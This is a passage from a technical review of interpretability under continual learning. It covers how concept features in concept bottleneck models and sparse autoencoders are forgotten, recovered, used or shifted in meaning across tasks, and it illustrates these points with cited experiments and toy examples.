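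One of the recovered features responded to bison. It was inactive after the second task, but after mapping it had a positive value on 77 images, compared with 76 originally. A classifier could predict it with an F1 of 0.80. The recovery wasn't perfect, because one of the nine images that now activated the feature most strongly showed a girl in a sombrero.

### When class accuracy gives a different ranking

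On two-task CIFAR-10, the four methods had very different class accuracies:

| | first task, just learned | first task, after the second | drop | second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain training | 93.30% | 66.94% | 26.36 | 96.36% |
| DER++ | 93.42% | 85.58% | 7.84 | 96.48% |
| LwF | 91.36% | 90.82% | 0.54 | 95.32% |
| EWC | 72.34% | 46.08% | 26.26 | 88.96% |

EWC lost about as much class accuracy as plain training and far more than DER++. Yet features that had gone inactive were substantially easier to decode under EWC and LwF than under DER++ and plain training. Filus and colleagues conclude that DER++ mainly preserves the network's outputs, while EWC and LwF better preserve its internal representations of the images.

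The result for LwF is easier to interpret than the one for EWC, which started 21 points behind plain training. EWC has no earlier weights to protect during the first task, so the shortfall probably comes from other training settings. Each SAE learned its features from a different network, and EWC's network may have had simpler features to begin with, such as colors and textures that almost any image network makes easy to read. The classifiers were tested only on features that had gone inactive, and these differed between methods. A fairer comparison would start all four methods from the same first-task network and use one SAE.

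Still, there is a plausible reason why replay might protect classes better than it protects concepts. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) found that even a small replay buffer keeps old classes linearly separable in the features, while the network's own classifier needs a much larger buffer to classify them well. Many boundaries fit a small set of stored images perfectly, but most of those boundaries are wrong for other images of the same classes.

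Their explanation draws on neural collapse, in which long training tends to move all training images of a class toward a single point in the feature space. If every gull photograph ended up at one point, gulls would be easy to recognize, but no readout could identify which photographs showed webbed feet. Replay keeps training the network on old classes, so it could erase differences between images of the same class while improving class accuracy. *Lost or Hidden?* doesn't test this explanation.

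Lanzillotta and colleagues found a much smaller gap between features and classifier when each task had its own output layer, as in the experiments by Filus and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 results may therefore underestimate how much trouble outdated readouts cause in CBMs that must choose among all classes at once.

### Was little really lost?

Filus and colleagues conclude that much of the information that seems forgotten has only become harder to access. Their finding that no feature was lost adds little support, because they count a feature as lost only if a classifier's F1 for it is exactly 0. That is almost impossible, since the classifier would have to miss every image that contains the feature. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain a feature and a classifier flips a coin for each image. It would find about 50 of the 100 and raise about 450 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.17. The feature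 would count as decodable although the classifier had learned nothing about it.

The study's example results are better than chance, but some are poor. For a bird feature that was inactive after plain training on CIFAR-10, the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.44. If it was equally accurate on images with and without the feature, about 70% of its detections were false. For another feature, which responded to cats and cars, the balanced accuracy was 0.75 and the F1 was 0.28.

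Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a very low F1 may mean the feature is only marginally recoverable. They chose 0 as the boundary because it is clear and avoids an arbitrary threshold, but they accept that partial degradation can amount to forgetting in practice. Comparing each classifier with one trained on shuffled labels would give a more useful boundary.

As with concept probes, even an accurate classifier may be inferring the feature from the class. CIFAR-10 has classes for birds, cats and automobiles, so a network that still recognizes those classes has most of the information needed to predict both of the features above.

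The information that remains after later training may also not come from the first task. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, trained networks on 19 tasks of five classes each, then trained others on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after a task, a refitted class probe was 12 to 23 points more accurate on the network that had learned the task than on the one that had skipped it. By the end of plain training, the difference was at most 2.3 points for each of the nine tasks reported. The remaining information could therefore also be learned from the other tasks.

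Hess and colleagues also propose dividing the loss on a task by what the network gained from it:

$$\text{relative forgetting}=\frac{\text{accuracy just after the task}-\text{accuracy later}}{\text{accuracy just after the task}-\text{accuracy just before the task}}$$

If a refitted probe scores 70% before a task, 85% after it and 72% at the end, its accuracy has dropped only 13 points, but that is 87% of the 15 points the network gained by learning the task. By this measure, the features in their experiments forgot about as much as the outputs did, except on the first few tasks. This challenges the more reassuring conclusion that Davari and colleagues drew from refitted probes. LwF was a partial exception because its networks still held some task-specific information, which fits its good results in the SAE study.

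The SAE study has no comparable control, such as training a network on the second task alone and then fitting a map from its activations to the original network's first-task activations. If that map also restored most of the features, recovering them in the study would be weak evidence that the network had retained them. A user who only wants a working "webbed feet" neuron might not care whether the network learned the concept on the first task or the second, but the difference matters when judging whether a training method prevents forgetting.

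### How much the linear map can explain

Besides undoing a rotation or a change of scale, the map can stretch some directions, shrink others and combine them in any proportion. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that activations that look far apart when the map may only rotate and rescale can look almost identical when any linear map with an offset is allowed. To check whether a concept has merely moved, a researcher could therefore first try applying the same shift to every activation, then a rotation with rescaling, and only then an unrestricted linear map.

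Like refitting a probe, fitting the map requires old images, and it also requires the activations they produced in the earlier network. Filus and colleagues present the map as a diagnostic tool, and keeping old data is reasonable for that purpose. Two of them have since used the SAEs during training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) penalize changes to old activations in the directions the SAE is most sensitive to, using stored images to decide where the penalty applies. This raised class accuracy over the strongest conventional baseline by 12.15 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.79 on CUB, but class accuracy doesn't show whether individual concepts survived better.

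A small nonlinear network did slightly worse than the linear map in most cases, and in the two exceptions it regained only one to three more features. Filus and colleagues infer that the recoverable part of the change is largely linear, though they acknowledge that a more expressive network might recover more. But a nonlinear network of this kind can closely approximate a linear map, so when it does worse, the cause is probably a problem with its training. The test therefore leaves open whether the activations contain anything that only a nonlinear map could recover.

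The robustness tests also cover only LwF on two-task Tiny-ImageNet, where mapping had already removed almost all of the apparent deletion. Filus and colleagues repeated the analysis ten times and tried six activity thresholds, five SAE batch sizes and four levels of sparsity. The results were broadly stable, although the share of features regained varied noticeably between runs. The tests provide little evidence on whether the results for EWC or DER++ are equally stable.

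### Are the features concepts?

Filus and colleagues describe SAE features as proxies for concepts. They checked that the SAEs explained more than 60% of the variance in the activations and that selected features responded to images with something visible in common. For one configuration, they also measured the similarity among images that activate the same feature. The features scored well above a baseline that randomly reassigned the image descriptions used to judge similarity.

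However, an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, SAEs with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also found that several common measures of SAE quality don't always distinguish a trained network from one with random weights.

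The similarity test in *Lost or Hidden?* has a weak baseline for the same reason. The image descriptions came from the network under study, so even a random direction in its activations would tend to group images that the network represents similarly. Comparing the features with random directions would be a harder test.

In a CBM, a researcher can avoid SAEs altogether by using the first task's concept neurons as the fixed reference. She can feed them the mapped activations and compare their scores with the concept labels. If an old neuron has weights $v$, its score becomes

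$$v\cdot(Wh_{t+s}+b)=(W^\top v)\cdot h_{t+s}+v\cdot b$$

This is also a linear readout of the new activations, so it cannot outperform the best possible refitted probe. But fitting the map takes no concept labels, and one map works for every concept. A refitted probe may succeed where the map fails, because fitting the map favors whatever varies most in the old activations, and webbed feet may account for very little of that variation.

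### Turning, fading and overlap

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting as a change in the geometry of features. Each feature $i$ has a vector $\phi_i$, whose direction shows where the network encodes the feature and whose length shows how strongly. Training can turn the vector or change its length. Either change can leave an old readout misaligned, which a new readout can fix. They regard the damage as permanent when the feature loses capacity, defined as

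$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

where the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. If "webbed feet" has the vector (1, 0) and "red crown" has (0, 1), both have a capacity of 1. If "red crown" turns to (0.6, 0.8), the vectors overlap and both capacities fall to 0.74. If "webbed feet" then fades to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.41 while that of "red crown" rises to 0.92.

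But a feature can lose capacity without becoming harder to recover. In this example, a readout with weights (2, −1.5) gives 1 for the faded "webbed feet" vector and exactly 0 for "red crown". The larger weights would amplify any noise, but the readout still separates the two features perfectly. A linear map could therefore restore some features that the capacity formula counts as damaged. When there are more features than dimensions, however, no set of linear readouts can cancel all the interference.

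Masip and colleagues tested their account on an artificial model that packed 80 known features into 20 dimensions. When consecutive tasks shared all their features but the old features were useless for the new task, relative accuracy loss was 0.36. When the features kept the same role, the loss was 0.21, and a refitted probe lost almost no accuracy. In that case the features had grown stronger, and the old readout failed because it had been fitted to weaker ones.

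Masip and colleagues then trained a small image network, a Vision Transformer, on five CIFAR-10 tasks of two classes each. They followed its features with a crosscoder, a type of SAE that learns one set of features for several versions of a network and gives each feature a separate vector in each version. For every task, they built a new classifier from the current vectors of its five most important features, weighted by their original importance. This should have restored accuracy if the features had only turned. It restored accuracy only for the first task, which shared features with the second, and barely helped the others. They conclude that fading was the main cause of forgetting.

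This conclusion is less optimistic than that of *Lost or Hidden?*, but the two studies tried different repairs. Masip and colleagues assembled their classifier from a formula and five features, while Filus and colleagues used thousands of images to fit a map that can amplify faded features and cancel overlap. The failure of the assembled classifier doesn't show that a fitted one would fail. When the network had to choose among all the classes, as most CBMs trained in stages do, fading was less pronounced and overlap seemed to matter more. Masip and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Several of the important features also seemed to track backgrounds such as asphalt and grass, so a preserved feature may not be one a user would want.

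### Following features across many checkpoints

A frozen SAE can only describe features that existed when it was trained, and it may misrepresent activations from other stages. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports this failure in the output layer of a small language model, where an SAE trained on the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) fitted that checkpoint but not early ones. In continual learning, a feature may therefore look inactive because the model's activations differ from those the SAE was trained on.

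Training a new SAE at each checkpoint creates a different problem, because feature 12 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 12 in another. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this by training one SAE on activations pooled from every checkpoint. Across 13 checkpoints of a language model learning mathematics, they found that most of the change was in about ten features. The features that grew stronger mainly concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps. Pooling lets the SAE include features that appear late, but each feature keeps a fixed direction. If the model's direction for "webbed feet" changed between checkpoints, it could look as though one feature had faded and an unrelated one had appeared.

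A crosscoder can record the turn because it has a separate vector for each checkpoint. But it computes one activation per input from all the checkpoints together, so the activation cannot show when a feature stopped responding. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) add a measure of how much each feature affects the model's answers at each checkpoint. They compared a language model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion words or word fragments of training. For a feature that detected "man", the three checkpoints accounted for 52%, 1% and 46% of its total effect, so anyone who looked only at the middle checkpoint would have thought the feature was gone.

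Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of two language models and matched features that responded to the same text. In each model, they found about 50 features that persisted through most of training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, these features already responded to much the same text as at the end of training, but their directions were still almost unrelated to their final ones.

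In the smaller model, putting the early directions back into the final version raised the prediction error by 0.96, about as much as removing the features (0.90). A feature can thus keep responding to the same things while its direction changes so much that the rest of the network can no longer use the old one. Such a feature would count as preserved when matched by response but as changed when compared by direction.

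Matching has its own source of error, because two SAEs trained on identical activations can find different features. Stecher and colleagues accept a match only if the correlation between responses is at least 0.5, and they count an unmatched feature as dead if it is no longer active. In some of these cases, the second SAE may only have failed to find the feature again. Training two SAEs on the same checkpoint gives an estimate of how often this happens when the network hasn't changed.

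## Does the classifier still use the concept?

A neuron can still score a concept correctly after every later task, even though the concept no longer affects which class the model predicts. A user who sees "webbed feet: 0.9" beside the answer "gull" will assume that the score contributed to the answer. Probes and activity counts can't confirm this, because they measure only the concept scores or the features beneath them. LA can't either, because it replaces the model's class layer with a new one.

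### What counts as use

In a linear class layer, a concept contributes its weight times its score. The total for class $k$ is

$$s_k=b_k+\sum_j w_{kj}\,\hat{c}_j$$

where $\hat{c}_j$ is the score of concept $j$, $w_{kj}$ is its weight for the class, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. In the toy model, "webbed feet" scores 0.9 on the gull photograph and has a weight of 2 for gulls and −2 for woodpeckers. It adds 1.8 to one total and subtracts 1.8 from the other, which accounts for 3.6 of the 4.0 points by which "gull" wins. Only the difference between classes matters. A concept that added 1.8 to every class would have no effect on the answer.

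A more general definition of a concept's use is how much the prediction changes when the concept's score is replaced. This definition also works for models without a linear class layer, but the result depends on the replacement value. For "webbed feet", that value could be the average score over the test images, say 0.5.

| "webbed feet" score | gull | woodpecker | margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged (0.9) | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
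| removed (0) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| averaged out (0.5) | 1.7 | −0.7 | 2.4 |
| corrected to the label (1) | 2.7 | −1.7 | 4.4 |

Removal is easy to interpret here because a score of 0 means "absent", but for a neuron that outputs logits, 0 means a probability of one half. Averaging out avoids this problem and measures how much the model relies on what is particular to this image. Correction measures how much the error in the score matters, so correcting a nearly right score has little effect, even if the model relies heavily on that score.

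The answer is still "gull" after each of these changes, and after removing "yellow bill" alone. But removing both concepts lowers the score for "gull" to −0.1 and raises the score for "woodpecker" to 0.3, so the prediction flips. When concepts occur together, one can be enough to support the prediction after the other is removed. Removing them one at a time and counting changed answers will then make it look as if the model uses neither. Reporting the change in margin as well, and removing related concepts as a group, helps avoid this mistake.

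### Following a concept from task to task

To track use, a researcher can keep a fixed set of $N$ old images and repeat the test after every task $t$:

$$U_j(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_t(x)\neq \hat{y}_t(x;\,\hat{c}_j\to\bar{c}_j)\big]$$

This is the share of images whose predicted class $\hat{y}_t$ changes when the average $\bar{c}_j$ replaces the score of concept $j$. With a linear class layer, she can also find out why a contribution changed. If the weight goes from $w$ to $w'$ and the score from $c$ to $c'$, then

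$$w'c'-wc=(w'-w)\,c+w'\,(c'-c)$$

Suppose the contribution of "webbed feet" to the gull total falls from 1.8 to 0.6. If the score has dropped from 0.9 to 0.3, the problem is in the concept neuron. If instead the weight has dropped from 2 to 0.67, the neuron works as well as before and the change is in the class layer.

Use can also fall for a good reason. Once the model has learned cormorants, a gull's closest rival may be a cormorant, which also has webbed feet. If webbed feet have a weight of 2 for both classes, the concept contributes nothing to the margin between them, even though its score and its weight for gulls haven't changed. Computing $U_j$ twice, once with only the original classes as possible answers and once with all classes, separates this effect from forgetting.

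### A classifier that bypasses the concept neurons

MuCIL is an extreme case because it computes its class scores from the concept vectors, without using the concept neurons. Agrawal and colleagues varied the weight given to those neurons' error during training. With a weight of zero, LA was 0.01 on both CUB and ImageNet-100, about chance level. Class accuracy was 0.79 to 0.81 on CUB and 0.78 to 0.80 on ImageNet-100, about the same as with concept training.

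At that setting, nothing trains the layer that turns concept vectors into scores, so it keeps its random starting values. The model then outputs arbitrary scores for "webbed feet" but classifies birds as well as before. Scores that matched the concept labels would have distinguished many species, because those labels differ between species. The high LA of a normally trained MuCIL comes from a separate training objective that isn't needed for classification.

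The experiment doesn't show what the concept vectors contain. A random readout takes one arbitrary weighted sum of each vector and could easily miss information that a trained probe would find. The classifier does use the vectors, since the class score is a sum over them, and concept $j$ contributes exactly $\mathbf{c}'_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_k$ to the score for class $k$. A researcher could drop the "webbed feet" vector from the sum and see which predictions change. But every vector draws on the whole image in the transformer layers, so the "webbed feet" vector might be contributing information about the bill. Class accuracy doesn't show what the vectors contain either, because it was still 0.80 on both datasets when Agrawal and colleagues also switched off the grounding error, which ties each vector to the text of its concept.

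### Preserved concepts with no weight

An ordinary CBM can also stop using its concepts, as an experiment with CI-CBM shows. This method keeps its image network fixed. In each phase, it trains the concept layer on the new images, with a distillation loss that holds the old neurons close to their earlier outputs, and then trains the class layer. The class layer needs examples of old classes too, but the method has kept only their average features. For each old class $p$, it finds the new class $n$ with the most similar average and shifts that class's features $f_n$ by the difference between the two averages:

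$$\hat{f}_p=f_n-\mu_n+\mu_p$$

If gulls average (4, 1) and cormorants average (3, 2), a cormorant photograph at (3.5, 1.5) becomes a synthetic gull at (4.5, 0.5). The current concept layer then scores the synthetic gull on every concept, including those added since the model learned gulls. The class layer trains on these scores and the real scores of the new classes. A sparsity penalty leaves each class with roughly 35 to 55 nonzero weights.

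Javadi and colleagues tested the two safeguards separately on CIFAR-100 in ten phases. They measured accuracy on all classes learned so far, averaged over the phases.

| distillation of old concepts | synthetic features for old classes | accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 26.2% |
| yes | no | 26.3% |
| no | yes | 68.2% |
| yes | yes | 68.8% |

Without synthetic features, the class layer trains on no examples of the old classes. Predicting an old class never lowers the training loss, so the weights for those classes go to zero, their biases become negative and their accuracy drops to zero. The figure of 26.3% fits this account. A model that recognized only the ten newest classes, with accuracy $a$, would score $a/t$ in phase $t$, or $0.29a$ on average over ten phases. If $a$ were 90%, the average would be 26.4%.

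The concept layer doesn't train on the synthetic features, so adding them should leave the concept neurons unchanged. Any probe, LA score or activity count computed from those neurons should also be the same with or without the synthetic features, yet class accuracy differs by 42.5 points. This is strong evidence that a model can keep a concept readable and active without using it.

With synthetic features still in use, removing distillation lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, although the neurons matched their concepts less well in the paper's own test. A class layer that is retrained in every phase can adapt to concept scores that have drifted.

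Freezing the old weights doesn't solve the problem. When Javadi and colleagues froze the weights of old classes and trained only those of new ones, accuracy was 63.5% with five phases, 55.2% with ten and 42.6% with twenty, compared with 68.8%, 68.8% and 67.8% for the full method. Frozen weights preserve the old role of "webbed feet" in recognizing gulls, but they prevent the model from using a later concept to tell gulls from cormorants. A metric that rewarded unchanged weights would therefore give the less accurate model a higher score.

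The sparsity penalty makes these weights easier to interpret. Without it, CI-CBM was about as accurate (68.6% with ten phases), but in the paper's example, a photograph of a sturgeon, even the strongest concepts each contributed little, and the many others together contributed most. Removing any one concept would therefore hardly change the model's output for that photograph.

Even in the sparse model, other concepts can replace missing ones. Withholding a random half of the concepts from training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 68.8% to 67.5%. On CUB, without "blue head" and "small, forked tail", the class layer gave weight to "blue eyes" and "small, rounded body" for the Tree Swallow. Javadi and colleagues describe these as semantically related alternatives. But tree swallows have dark eyes, so the "blue eyes" neuron was probably useful because it responded to the blue head.

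### Letting old classes use new concepts

RetroCBM avoids synthetic features by storing statistics that allow an exact refit. Let $z$ be the features of an image, $u$ the image-text model's vector for the image and $e_j$ its vector for the text of concept $j$, so that the concept's target score is $u\cdot e_j$. To train a linear predictor for the concept on old images, one needs the average of the features multiplied by that score. Because $e_j$ is the same for every image, it can be taken outside the average:

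$$\mathbb{E}\big[z\,(u\cdot e_j)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[z\,u^\top\big]\,e_j$$

The model can store $\mathbb{E}[zu^\top]$ before anyone has thought of the concept, so if "webbed feet" first appears with geese, the discarded duck photographs still help to train its neuron. The same approach works for the class layer because the concept scores are a linear function of $z$. Each class's average features and the average of $zz^\top$ are enough to calculate the squared class error over all past images for any choice of weights. Ji and colleagues compared this with a version that kept every image's features, and the results were identical apart from rounding error.

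They then held the concept neurons fixed and either froze the old-class weights or refitted them. Refitting raised accuracy on old classes by 8.05 to 18.53 points across nine settings on CUB, CIFAR-100 and a collection of aircraft photographs. They also compared two ways of refitting all the old-class weights, letting each class use either only the concepts known when it arrived or all the concepts so far. With ten phases, access to later concepts added 7.39 points on CUB and 6.60 on the aircraft photographs. Old classes therefore benefit when the classifier changes which concepts it uses, and a measure of use shouldn't count those changes as damage.

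Ji and colleagues also follow one late concept, "yellow crown", through two predictions. The concept arrived in the fourth phase.

| | photograph of a Prothonotary Warbler | photograph of a Hooded Warbler |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow crown" score | 2.97 | 3.13 |
| contribution to "Prothonotary Warbler" | +0.63 | +0.67 |
| contribution to "Hooded Warbler" | −1.19 | −1.25 |
| effect on the margin | 1.82 toward the right answer | 1.92 toward the wrong answer |

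The model predicted "Prothonotary Warbler" both times. It used the concept in the same way and to nearly the same extent, so a measure of use would rate the two cases alike. The contributions don't show whether the concept's score was right. Male Hooded Warblers have a yellow face and a black crown, so the neuron may be responding to yellow anywhere on the head. The contributions also don't prove that the concept caused the mistake. Removing the concept would change the answer to "Hooded Warbler" only if the wrong class had won by less than 1.92 points.

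Correcting all the concept scores at once comes closer to measuring how much the classifier depends on such errors. Ji and colleagues replaced every predicted score with the image-text model's score and counted how often two similar classes swapped places in the ranking. At its strongest setting, their training penalty on this kind of error roughly halved the rate of these swaps on CUB, but it also lowered class accuracy by about 12 points. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from errors that happened to separate similar species. But the penalty also discourages large differences in weight between similar classes, which can be useful when the concept scores are right.

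### Why a readable concept may be unused

Researchers who study language models have argued for years that detecting a property with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these models still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

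Most of this information came from the word vectors that the models started with. When the models started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.07% and 63.75%. A similar caution applies to CI-CBM and RetroCBM when they use a fixed, pretrained image network. Because the image features never change, a probe refitted on them will detect "webbed feet" as easily after the last task as after the first, whatever the class layer does.

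In Ravichander and colleagues' artificial task, models had to compare the first letters of two strings. Probes could detect whether a string contained an irrelevant letter, even when the researchers had inserted it at random. Smaller models retained less of this information. A failed probe can therefore be stronger evidence about use than a successful one, since a model can't use information it doesn't have.

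*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested directly whether the language model BERT uses a property, by removing the property from its activations and measuring how much worse the model performed. The researchers trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the direction it found, and repeated this until no new probe could do much better than always giving the most common answer. BERT then had to predict words from the altered activations, a task on which it was 94% accurate before any removal.

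| property | probe accuracy | word accuracy after removing it | after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| detailed part of speech | 89.50% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| coarse part of speech | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| names of people, places and so on | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% |

The random directions are a necessary control because removing the detailed part of speech meant deleting 585 of the 768 dimensions, which would harm almost any model. A probe could easily detect the start of a phrase, but removing this property did no harm when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing the same property lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, slightly more than removing random directions did. A property's importance can therefore depend on whether the word is hidden. They found no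 correlation between probe accuracy and importance, though with only six properties they could have missed a moderate one.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made this distinction within a single probe, which detects from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

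The first figure partly reflects the selection method, because the researchers chose those features for their influence on the output. The gap was also smaller, at 12.2% versus 8.5%, when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Still, the features most closely aligned with the probe had surprisingly little effect on the answers.

The method used to fit the probe can contribute to this problem. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that ordinary least-squares probes can accurately decode a quantity from a direction even when changing the activations along that direction doesn't have the expected effect. Penalizing large probe weights largely fixed this, with the penalty strength chosen by testing such changes.

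### What a removal test can get wrong

A weakness of removal tests is that they rely on a probe to find what to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use features of the main task even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. A common method of training classifiers chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between "present" and "absent" examples. If a task feature is correlated with the concept among the examples closest to the boundary, tilting the boundary toward that feature widens the gap.

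Suppose a network represents each bird with two numbers, one for the bill and one for the feet, and its class layer looks only at the bill. A positive first number means "gull". The foot number is 2 for webbed feet and −2 otherwise. Because most gulls have both features, the probe for webbed feet learns the tilted direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Now take a gull at (1, 2) and delete the probe's direction:

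$$(1,\,2)-2.2\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(-0.32,\,0.24)$$

The bill number has become negative, so the model no longer predicts "gull". A reader of this removal test would conclude that the model had been using the feet, although the class layer never used them. Deleting the correct direction would have left (1, 0), and the model would still have predicted "gull".

Elazar and colleagues check for accidental damage by giving the model the true value of the removed property and retraining the final layer. If accuracy recovers, they conclude that the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. This control would not catch this error, because what remains of each bird's representation is a known mixture of bill and feet. A class layer that receives the foot label can work out the bill from that mixture and recover its accuracy.

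Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real text classifiers. Removing the concept destroyed more task information when the concept and the task were more closely correlated, and at the strongest correlations the classifier did no better than chance. When a classifier didn't use the concept to begin with, removing it either reduced the classifier's accuracy or made the classifier depend on the concept.

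Per-class labels make this worse. In the toy model's first task, "webbed feet" and "gull" are the same label, so removing all linear information about one also removes it for the other. Accuracy must then fall to chance, whether or not the model was using the concept. Unchanged accuracy is easier to interpret because, if the removal was complete, it shows that the model can classify without the concept.

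A CBM allows a cleaner test, because the researcher can replace the "webbed feet" score directly, without using a probe to find it. This measures exactly how much the class layer depends on that score, but it may miss some of the prediction's dependence on webbed feet, since leakage can carry information about them through the other scores.

### Correcting concepts by hand

A user intervention is a form of correction test. If the prediction improves, the class layer must be using at least some of the corrected scores.

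If correcting a concept score changes nothing, the class layer may ignore the concept, or the score may already have been right. Changing correct scores to wrong ones separates these cases, because only a model that uses the concept will do worse. In CI-CBM without synthetic features, neither kind of edit would change the total for an old class, because its weights are zero and only the bias remains.

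The size of the improvement is also a poor measure of how the classifier's use of the concepts changes over time. Suppose correcting the concepts raises accuracy on old birds by 2 points after the first task and by 15 points after the fifth. The class layer may depend on the concepts no more than before, and the gain may be larger only because the concept scores got worse and left more to correct. Applying the same fixed change to each score after every task avoids this problem.

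With per-class labels, an intervention can also reveal the answer, because a full list of corrected concept values can identify the species regardless of what the photograph shows. Correcting only a few concepts reveals less, and per-image labels reduce the problem further because they describe the particular bird.

The right corrected value isn't always clear, either. "Present" is 1 in the toy model, but RetroCBM's "yellow crown" scores were around 3. Even when the values are clear, a class layer that learned from leaky scores may classify badly when given true labels, as happened in one of the models that Parisini and colleagues tested.

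Editing one score can also create a combination that never occurred in training, such as a bird with webbed feet and every other feature of a woodpecker. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) restates a standard from earlier work on language models that an intervention should change one factor, disturb the rest as little as possible, and have an effect in the direction predicted beforehand. Raising the "webbed feet" score should favor gulls over woodpeckers. If it does the opposite, the model uses the neuron, but not in the way the neuron's name suggests.

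The MuCIL interventions test only the separate linear layer trained on the concept neurons, not the model's own classifier. Agrawal and colleagues picked images that this layer had misclassified and changed some of the wrong concept scores. In one case, raising the scores for concepts related to "beak", "tail and feathers" and "tree" changed the answer from "hammerhead shark" to "jay". This shows that the neurons can support a classifier that responds sensibly to corrections.

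### Decodable and in use

The four combinations have different consequences for whoever reads the explanation. In this table, "decodable" means the label can be read from the concept scores themselves.

| decodable | in use | example | what the displayed concept means for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | "webbed feet" and "yellow bill" together in the toy model | It describes the image and affected the answer. |
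| yes | no | concepts of old classes in CI-CBM without synthetic features | It may describe the image correctly, but it no longer supports the old class. |
| no | yes | a "webbed feet" neuron that now tracks the brightness of the picture but has kept its weight | Something affected the answer, but it wasn't webbed feet. |
| no | no | MuCIL's concept neurons without concept training | The score is arbitrary and had no effect on the answer. |

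## Does the concept still mean the same thing?

A concept neuron has a stable meaning if it responds to the same attribute after every task, in both old and new classes. The "webbed feet" neuron should score a gull highly because of its feet, and do the same for a goose introduced three tasks later. A concept can be decodable, active and in use without having a stable meaning. Researchers usually test those properties on birds the model already knows, in which several attributes tend to occur together, so these tests can miss that a neuron now responds to a different attribute.

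Suppose the neuron detects webbed feet perfectly after the first task, and training on cormorants then turns it into a detector of water. A researcher tests both versions on 100 old photographs and on two new birds, geese and dippers. Dippers are songbirds that feed in streams and have no webbing.

| photographs | feet detector correct | water detector correct |
|---|---|---|
| 45 gulls beside water | 45 | 45 |
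| 5 gulls on rooftops | 5 | 0 |
| 48 woodpeckers in woods | 48 | 48 |
| 2 woodpeckers beside a stream | 2 | 0 |
| 50 geese on grass | 50 | 0 |
| 50 dippers in streams | 50 | 0 |

On the old birds, concept accuracy falls only from 100% to 93%, and the neuron is active on 47 photographs instead of 50. If the class layer keeps its weights, the score still affects the prediction. On the new birds, the neuron is wrong every time. A neuron that had learned to recognize the species would be even harder to detect, because it would get all 100 old photographs right and still miss the geese.

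Stability also differs from correctness. A neuron that has responded to water since the first task has a stable meaning and the wrong name.

### How far the matched regions move

Rymarczyk and colleagues, who coined the term "interpretability concept drift", also gave a formula for it. Their model, ICICLE, divides an image into a grid of patches and compares each patch with each prototype. If $d$ is the distance between the two vectors and $\eta$ is a tiny constant, the similarity is

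$$sim=\log\frac{d+1}{d+\eta}$$

which is large for a near-perfect match and close to zero for a distant one. Drift is the average absolute change in similarity over the $H\times W$ patches of an image when the model trains on a new task:

$$ICD=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\left|sim_{ij}^{\text{before}}-sim_{ij}^{\text{after}}\right|$$

The formula mixes two kinds of change, as an image with only four patches shows.

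| | foot | bill | wing | water | ICD | best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the new task | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | | foot |
| every similarity falls | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | foot |
| the match moves | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | water |

Only the last row shows a change of meaning. The other kind of change is common in practice. Rymarczyk and colleagues found that similarities to old prototypes drop as the image network trains on new classes, so they add a constant to each earlier task's class scores to compensate.

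Their experiments therefore also measure overlap, the area that a prototype matches both before and after later training, divided by the total area it matches at one or both times. With four tasks, the mean overlap was 0.151 for plain fine-tuning, 0.188 for Learning without Forgetting (LwF), 0.334 for Elastic Weight Consolidation and 0.728 for ICICLE. If the matched regions stayed the same size, ICICLE's prototypes kept about 84% of their original region and the fine-tuned ones about 26%.

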